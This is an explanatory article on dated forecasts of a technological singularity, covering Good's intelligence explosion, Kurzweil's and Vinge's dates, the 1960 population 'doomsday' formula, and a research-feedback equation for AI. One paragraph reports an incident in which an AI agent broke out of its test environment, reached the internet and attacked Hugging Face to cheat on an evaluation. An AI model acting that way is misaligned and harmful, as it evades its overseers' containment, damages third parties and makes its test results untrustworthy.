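# Forecasts of the Technological Singularity and Proposals to Delay It

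## What is a technological singularity, and what is being dated?

A technological singularity is a supposed point when technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, as AI systems help build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, until people can no longer keep up. Published dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century and later, and some critics expect no singularity. People who fear it have proposed ways to delay it, from halting AI research to limiting who may use the results. Writers have used the word for several different events, so a date or proposal is hard to interpret without knowing which event it concerns.

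Futurists borrowed the term "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. On a graph of the quantity over time, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit would intervene, and the model would stop fitting the world before that date. It could still be a good model until then, just as exponential growth describes a new population well until overcrowding sets in.

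### Origins of the idea

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is a sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam gave no date or mechanism in that sentence and did not mention intelligent machines.

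The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces an earlier version of the idea by Good to 1959 and a related warning by Alan Turing to 1951.

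Good's argument is short, and it hides several steps. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote them out:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is that, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these steps or deny that intelligence is a single thing comparable across systems. Chalmers qualified every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. The argument concerns only what happens if nobody intervenes, so deliberate delay does not contradict it.

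Chalmers also distinguished the growth of intelligence from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster without thinking better. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the new chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers thought the process might go far beyond human capacity before reaching a physical limit.

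Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the name "singularity" in 1983 and made it famous ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can simulate "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. An entity that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass people as people surpass animals, and people could no more predict its actions than a rabbit could predict theirs. Vinge saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed by 2030. He considered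 superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, von Neumann's accelerating technology would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its most popular meaning, which is also a gentler one. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly and ends in a merger of human thought with technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) still places it around 2045 and describes virtual neurons in the cloud extending people's brains. Kurzweil calls the word a metaphor because rates of change will stay finite. He uses it to mean that today's minds cannot comprehend the shift, but he expects people to adapt as it happens because their own minds will improve along with the machines.

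### Three meanings that can come apart

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished three ideas of the singularity: Vinge's limit to prediction, Good's runaway feedback loop, and Kurzweil's general acceleration of technology, which is smooth enough to extrapolate. The modest versions support one another, since technology does speed up, smarter minds would make the future stranger, and they would probably work on making smarter minds. The bold versions conflict, because anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future beyond that arrival is predictable and that superhuman designers would not break the trend by working faster than human ones.

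A forecaster can hold one of these views and reject another. Vinge did not count acceleration alone as a singularity, and Kurzweil predicts in some detail what happens past the point where Vinge thought prediction would fail. Those who accept a feedback loop disagree about how it would unfold. *What are the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a long dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump, driven by an AI improving itself in one place, and Hanson for a gradual process spread across many. At the time of that discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was "very likely" but still predicted a slow takeoff. Takeoff here means the period between AI that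 can do AI research and AI far beyond human experts.

Of the three meanings, the feedback loop is the easiest to date because it has stages that an observer could in principle recognise, such as when a machine can take over a given part of AI research. Recent forecasters mostly date these stages. A limit to prediction is harder to date because it depends on who is predicting and how far ahead, and a steady exponential curve has no special point to date.

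### Why a date needs a milestone

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the remark and an incident from the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, objected that this was not a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task set by people rather than goals they had chosen, could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

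The two men were applying different standards for a singularity, not disagreeing about the facts. Altman had argued a year earlier for a "gentle" singularity, a gradual transformation during which daily life still feels normal. By that standard, almost any month of impressive progress counts as confirmation. Jackson was asking about autonomy and loss of control, which are separate from ability, since a machine could outdo every human researcher and still obey. No observation could settle the argument, because neither man had named a result that would show the other to be right.

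Forecasters avoid this by choosing a specific milestone. The oldest is general human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that could replace people in most mental work. This milestone has become less useful. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit organisation SaferAI, pointed out in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian account of a Guardian story, that the term made sense when AI systems played only chess and Go. Today's systems are already fairly general, and people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

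The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. No company will run that test, so forecasters have to rely on something they can measure, such as the length of the programming tasks that AI completes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

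Besides writing software, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), includes that judgement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Good's loop can then run without human researchers.

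Superintelligence ranks above SAR. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including law, medicine and persuasion. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes of a superintelligence that "can fully automate AI R&D", which is only SAR on the AI Futures Project's stricter scale. His date for "superintelligence" and the project's therefore refer to different events.

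The automation of all human work, including plumbing, nursing and construction, usually comes last. It requires robots and factories as well as software, and customers and regulators must accept the machines. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk whom HotNews.ro also quotes, says enormous real-world inertia will hold back full social change. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect SAR within a year or two and the end of human work decades later. The order isn't fixed, since robots could take over some manual trades before any machine runs a laboratory.

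### Median, mode and tail

Even with the milestone fixed, a careful forecast is a spread of probabilities over many years, which people in the field call a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives these invented figures for some milestone:

| Period of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 70% |
| 2035–2049 | 15% | 85% |
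| 2050 or later, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches one half, here the end of 2029. The tail is the long stretch of small probabilities after the median. Because the most likely year can still be unlikely, this forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 while betting three to one against that year.

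The median can also move a long way on little evidence. If the forecaster shifts five percentage points from 2029 to the last row, and spreads the 20% for 2030–2034 evenly over those five years, the median jumps to 2031 while the mode does not change.

Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. One reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that computing power and the number of human researchers are expected to grow more slowly further into the future. If the milestone does not come during the present rush of investment, each later year brings less progress towards it, and the remaining probability is spread over decades.

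News reports can blur these distinctions. In January 2026 HotNews.ro reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now thought autonomous coding would probably come in the early 2030s instead of 2027. The same report mentioned that the authors had called their scenario only one possibility. A scenario may be set in a different year from its authors' median forecast, so comparing the two can exaggerate a change of mind. The report may also have attributed the forecast of a colleague, Eli Lifland, to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, but the group's website showed Lifland's settings by default. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* announced a switch to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce the confusion.

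### Compute and training

Most of the forecasts, and many of the proposals for delay, depend on compute, the computing power used to make or run an AI system. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Engineers measure compute by counting the individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model also takes compute, as do the experiments researchers run to find better methods.

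Researchers also find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters multiply this gain by the gain from chips to get the growth in effective compute. If a company has four times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need a third of the operations, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. To date the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires and then projects when a company will have that much.

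The same multiplication links compute to Good's feedback loop. In the models that Ord examines, the amount of research labour that AI supplies equals compute times efficiency, so better software yields more research labour from the same chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three areas where AI could speed up its own progress, namely software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is likely to start first and run fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. A government that wants to slow the loop can see factories and data centres, but the ideas that improve software are harder to see.

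### Four things called delay

Proposals to postpone a singularity differ in what they would slow. A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a time. Pacing lets development continue below a set speed; Ord's list of restrictions includes a limit on how much capability may rise per month. A company can also finish a model but withhold it from customers or the public. Governments or firms can slow diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users, businesses and countries.

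These measures affect different milestones, and only a pause or pacing acts directly on the feedback loop. SAR depends on what happens inside one company, so a laboratory does not delay it by withholding its best model from the public while using that model to develop the next one. Withholding the model may even bring SAR closer, because chips that would have served customers can be used for research. Slower diffusion mainly delays the automation of ordinary work, although lower revenue might eventually mean fewer chips.

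Deliberate delay also changes how to read the dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a pause in spring 2027 and the year ended without SAR, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its assumption would not have held.

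## How have growth curves been turned into dates?

Several well-known dates for a singularity come from extending a curve. A forecaster finds a formula that fits past values of some quantity, such as world population or computing power, and uses it to project future values. Only some formulas produce a date by themselves.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate stays the same however large it becomes. At 2% a year it doubles roughly every 35 years, for as long as the growth lasts. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with size. In the simplest case, a quantity that has doubled also grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Here are two quantities that both start at 100 and grow at first by 2% a year:

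| Year | Exponential: size | Growth rate | Hyperbolic: size | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 100 | 2% |
| 25 | 165 | 2% | 200 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 212 | 2% | 400 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 240 | 2% | 800 | 16% |
| 50 | 272 | 2% | infinite | infinite |

The hyperbolic doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, each half as long as the last. Their total never exceeds 50 years, so the formula itself determines the date. Chalmers's example of programs that design faster chips for themselves has the same pattern.

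The exponential quantity is finite in every year, so a forecaster has to choose a level that matters to get a date from it. The quantity reaches 10,000 after 230 years and a million after 460, and the curve provides no basis for choosing between those levels.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, identifies a hyperbola by plotting one divided by the quantity against time. For simple hyperbolic growth, the points form a straight line that falls to zero at the date of the singularity.

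### The population "doomsday" of 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be an exception, because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping itself alive. The three authors let the growth rate rise with population and used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, to find out how steeply. The rate turned out to rise almost exactly in proportion to population, which gave this formula for the number of people, N, in year t:

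N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bracket shrinks to zero in mid-November 2026, and N becomes infinite. The choice of the 13th was probably a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the date had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032. That margin reflected the scatter of the 24 estimates around the curve, but not the possibility that population would stop following the curve.

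| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | about 6.1 billion | over 10% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.9 billion | more than three times too high |

A 7% error was typical of the fit, so the formula did well for 1960, and it continued to do well for a long time. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

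Writers disagree about when population stopped following the curve. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives 1961, whereas the historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), gives about 1993. The dates differ because growth slowed long before the total fell below the curve. According to IBTimes UK, annual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963. The formula required only about 1.5% that year and would not require 2.3% until 1984. Population had therefore risen above the curve, which did not overtake it until the mid-1990s. In 1987 the forecast would still have looked successful judged by the total alone, although growth had stopped accelerating more than twenty years earlier.

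Population growth stopped following the curve because people began having fewer children than they could afford to raise, a change called the demographic transition. Contraception, education and paid work for women, and the move to cities all contributed. The curve would have failed eventually even without this change. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts demographers' early objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. By the middle of 2025, the formula required it to double faster than that.

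Accounts differ on how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the date. The complex-systems researcher Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He thinks it was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to press people to limit population growth before nature did. The paper did propose halving the birth rate, and MacEachern notes that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. But MacEachern also records that when mathematicians and demographers called the work absurd, its authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. The date was at least conditional, since the paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two thousand years.

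About 8.3 billion people were alive on Friday, 13 November 2026, going by the figure in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. A month earlier, *Science* had published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that the hyperbola "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Birchenall accepts the mathematics but faults the assumption that the conditions of the period were permanent. He says that someone who extended Neolithic trends from 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he urges the same caution about AI, where present progress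 may be real without leading to endless acceleration.

Yakovenko's longer series, which begins in 10,000 BCE, supports Birchenall. World population followed one accelerating curve until about 1700, and that curve points to a singularity in 3130. Growth then sped up, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the data from 1700 to 2000 point to 2030. The same method applied in 1690 would have put the singularity eleven centuries later.

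Even data from a single period can fit a wide range of singularity dates. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who imposed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on figures up to 2000. All three gave curves close to a simple hyperbola, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the World in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the 1960 model, gets a reasonable fit even with a date of 2100.

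Yakovenko replaces the infinity in the growth curve with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The world has already passed that number by the United Nations' count, although he fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The UN expects about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s.

### From population to invention and output

A curve can fit the data well without explaining why a quantity accelerates. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for population in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Twice as many people should produce twice as many useful ideas, and once somebody has invented the plough, everyone can use it. In farming societies, better technology mostly fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before. A larger population therefore invented faster, which made it grow faster. Together, these effects make the growth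 rate proportional to population, as in von Foerster's formula.

Kremer compared estimates of population over a million years with the growth rates that followed and found the two roughly proportional for most of that time. He also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the others, around 1500 and after. The Old World had in fact advanced the furthest and Tasmania the least. This evidence is suggestive, but there were only a handful of regions, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

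The theory also helps to explain why hyperbolic growth ended. Technology kept improving after the 1960s, but people used the gains to become richer and had smaller families, so inventions no longer led to more inventors at the old rate. AI could in principle restore that link, because a company can add computers without waiting for children to grow up. Whether the resulting growth would be hyperbolic depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

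Population may be the wrong thing to measure for the modern period. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, instead used the value of everything the world produces, going back twelve thousand years. Its model allowed for random shocks, so it gave a spread of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that steady growth may not be the world economy's natural state, and that the economy could take off or collapse.

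If world output followed a simple hyperbola ending in 2047, Roodman's date, it would now be growing by about 5% a year, and by 10% in 2037. Growth has averaged only about 3% a year in recent decades. This does not refute Roodman's forecast, because his curve is more complicated and a random process can lag for a while. But anyone who relies on his date has to expect growth to start accelerating again soon.

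*Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the hyperbola with another reading of the long record, a sum of exponentials. If 99% of an economy is farming that grows by 0.1% a year and the other 1% is industry that grows by 3%, total growth starts at 0.13% and rises for generations as industry's share increases. This looks much like a hyperbola, but growth then levels off at 3%, so there is no singularity. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to settle which account is right. Under the sum of exponentials, growth could still accelerate again if some new activity grew faster than industry, but no one could predict the date from the old data.

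### Kurzweil's thresholds and Vinge's window

Kurzweil bases his dates on exponential growth, so he has to choose the thresholds himself. He plots how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, which has risen steeply for more than a century. He then extends the curve to estimate when that amount will reach some multiple of what a human brain can do.

*Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* column, ties the 2029 date for human-level AI to machines capable of a trillion operations a second. Ordinary graphics cards reached that speed around 2008, so it cannot be the whole argument. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the requirement for a working simulation of one brain ten thousand times higher, at 10^16 operations a second. Kurzweil expected the hardware to arrive first and allowed more time for the software, so the 2029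 date is partly a judgement about how fast people would learn to write it.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation of computing capacity. Ten billion human brains, each performing 10^16 operations a second, have a combined capacity of 10^26 operations a second. Kurzweil projected that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. He called that point the singularity. He also expected machines to match the total capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, but considered that change too small to call the singularity. Using this lower threshold would put the singularity more than ten years earlier without changing any of his numbers. The calculation also equates computing capacity with intelligence, although a fast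 machine with poor software achieves little.

Kurzweil has not changed either date. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that many experts thought 2029 far too optimistic when he first named it in 1999. The date now looks ordinary. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that he expected artificial general intelligence in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had estimated five to ten years the previous December.

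Their agreement is some credit to Kurzweil, who made a specific forecast early. It is weaker support for his method, because Hassabis's growing confidence comes partly from AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Hassabis has also listed memory and continuous learning among the unsolved problems, and has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments' attention. The 2045 date is harder to judge so far. It depends on people merging with machines, partly through tiny robots that would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s, and nobody has demonstrated anything of the kind.

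Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He drew on the trend in hardware but fitted no formula. The singularity did not come before 2005, and about four years remain until 2030. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, and greater-than-human intelligence follows within about three years, Vinge's range could still prove correct.

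### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

Sceptics attribute all these dates to wishful thinking. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named the Maes–Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected the technology at about the time they would turn seventy. Kelly concluded more generally that people date their hopeful predictions just early enough to benefit if they come true.

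Some famous forecasts seem to fit the pattern of predicting humanlike AI within the forecaster's own lifetime. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated forecasts, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that machines with average human intelligence were three to eight years away, and Hans Moravec said in 1988 that humanlike computers would come by about 2010. All three could expect to live that long, but so can almost anyone in middle age who says "twenty years", whatever their motives. The archive is also a poor sample of forecasts because it collects mistakes.

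Testing the law properly requires checking whether older forecasters predict nearer dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that MIRI had helped to gather. Where they knew a forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with the person's life expectancy. If the law held, the dates should have clustered shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala found the dates scattered widely before and after those deaths, with no sign of the law.

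They found, however, that more than a third of the forecasters placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to matter but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. This pattern is a better reason than mortality to distrust a forecast, because a date that retreats as the years pass carries little information.

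Kurzweil doesn't fit either charge neatly. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, an age most people born when he was can't expect to reach. But he also predicts that by the early 2030s medicine will add at least a year to life expectancy every year, so by his own reckoning he has a fair chance of living until then. Neither he nor Hassabis has kept the event at a comfortable distance. Kurzweil has kept the same 2029 date for 27 years, so it is now three years away instead of thirty, and Hassabis has moved his date earlier.

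### Five AI metrics and a Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied the hyperbola directly to AI. Its author chose five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the gap between major model releases
- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot
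- the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow

For each series, the author tried a range of singularity dates and checked how well a hyperbola fitted with each. If a series curves towards a finite date, the fit should peak at that date. For four of the five series, the fit kept improving as the date moved later, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line. Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date, which the post gives to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034.

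That date depends entirely on the data series for papers. Without that series, the date moves to whatever limit the author sets for the search. After a reader found three wrong exam scores, the author corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond, because the scores had never affected it. The Copilot series had only two data points, and a hyperbola of this kind can pass through any two points.

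The author concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The claim about machines doesn't follow from the fits. Exam scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100%, so those series had to flatten however capable the models became. The author also took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Only the number of papers produced a date. That series had no such ceiling, and the author fitted it without taking its logarithm.

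## Could AI that improves AI produce a singularity?

AI could restart the loop that Kremer described, with automated researchers in place of a growing population. Recent writers have modeled this loop by adapting an existing economic equation for how research effort turns into progress. In their model, a singularity occurs if the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

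### The self-improvement equation

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying law in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is the efficiency of the software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time.
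- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice the labour brings twice the progress. If it is lower, researchers duplicate some of one another's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

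growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With a β of 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A fixed number of human researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed steady progress to growth in the number of researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The labour available is L = C × A, where C is the compute that a company devotes to research, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. Tom Davidson and three colleagues used this step in a 2026 economics paper, and Ord traces it back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

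growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c stands for δ × C^λ, which is constant as long as compute stays constant. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. The returns ratio, r = λ ÷ β, shows which effect is stronger. If r is below 1, growth slows with every doubling. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so growth is hyperbolic.

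The date follows from the same equation. Write ε (epsilon) for λ − β, and g for the growth rate at the start. When ε is positive, 1 ÷ A^ε falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero A is infinite. That happens after a time

T = 1 ÷ (ε × g)

Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt. His r exceeds 1 in the same cases as the ratio, but their values can differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3. From here on, r means the ratio.

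### A singularity in 16.65 months

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a return to effort (λ) of 1.40 and a difficulty parameter (β) of 1.01, which make r 1.386 and ε 0.39. Both values come from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. Efficiency initially grows at 0.154 per month, a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. In this example, the singularity comes after 1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

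| Doublings | Efficiency, compared with the start | Months since the start | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 15.5 | 15 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 16.6 | about 220 |
| no limit | infinite | 16.65 | infinite |

Li and colleagues use these figures to illustrate their mathematics and say that they are not forecasts. The figures measure time from the point when AI does all the research, and the equation does not predict when that will be.

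The two decimal places are also misleading. Because growth accelerates from the first day, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, not 4.5. If it takes 4.5 months, the singularity moves to 19 months.

The value of λ matters more. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. Ord's version of the law caps λ at 1. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r drops to 0.99 and there is no singularity. If β falls along with λ, so that r stays at 1.386, the singularity comes after 23 months, so r determines whether the model has a singularity but not its timing.

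### Chance and early warning

Real improvements arrive one at a time and at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues therefore replace the smooth curve with a random process in which each improvement multiplies A by the same factor and the average wait for the next one shrinks as A grows. In their model, a singularity is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but there is a range of possible dates instead of a single one. The range is wider if progress consists of a few large improvements than if it consists of many small ones.

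They also calculate how soon an observer could recognise the acceleration. The observer times the gaps between improvements and then decides whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. All times in this table are in months from the start:

| Each improvement raises efficiency by | Average date of singularity | 90% range | Improvements the observer must see | Average time they take | Average time left |
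|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Many small improvements give earlier warning than a few large ones, although an observer needs to see more of them. If each improvement doubles efficiency, nine are enough, but less than a tenth of the expected time remains when the ninth arrives.

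The test assumes that the observer sees every improvement, knows the initial pace and knows exactly what degree of acceleration to look for, whereas outsiders see only papers and product releases. Li and colleagues suspect that an observer who did not know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. No one knows which row of the table resembles real AI research, either, because the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data. People already interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see Good's loop beginning and others who compare AI research assistants to spreadsheets replacing paper.

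Waiting also doesn't reduce the forecast's uncertainty relative to the time left. When each improvement doubles efficiency, the expected time left is about 4.2 times the current doubling time, whatever has happened so far. Someone who needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The worked example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short.

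### Why the loop has to get faster

All of these calculations assume that improved AI starts contributing to research at once. In practice, a company has to train and deploy the new model first. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian news report on Chan and colleagues' paper, lists training time as one obstacle, because a large model takes three months or more to train.

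Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, however short the delay and however large r is. Suppose the delay is three months. Systems that exist today then do all the research of the next three months, and a finite workforce makes finite progress in that time. Each later three-month period begins with a larger but still finite workforce, so its progress is finite too.

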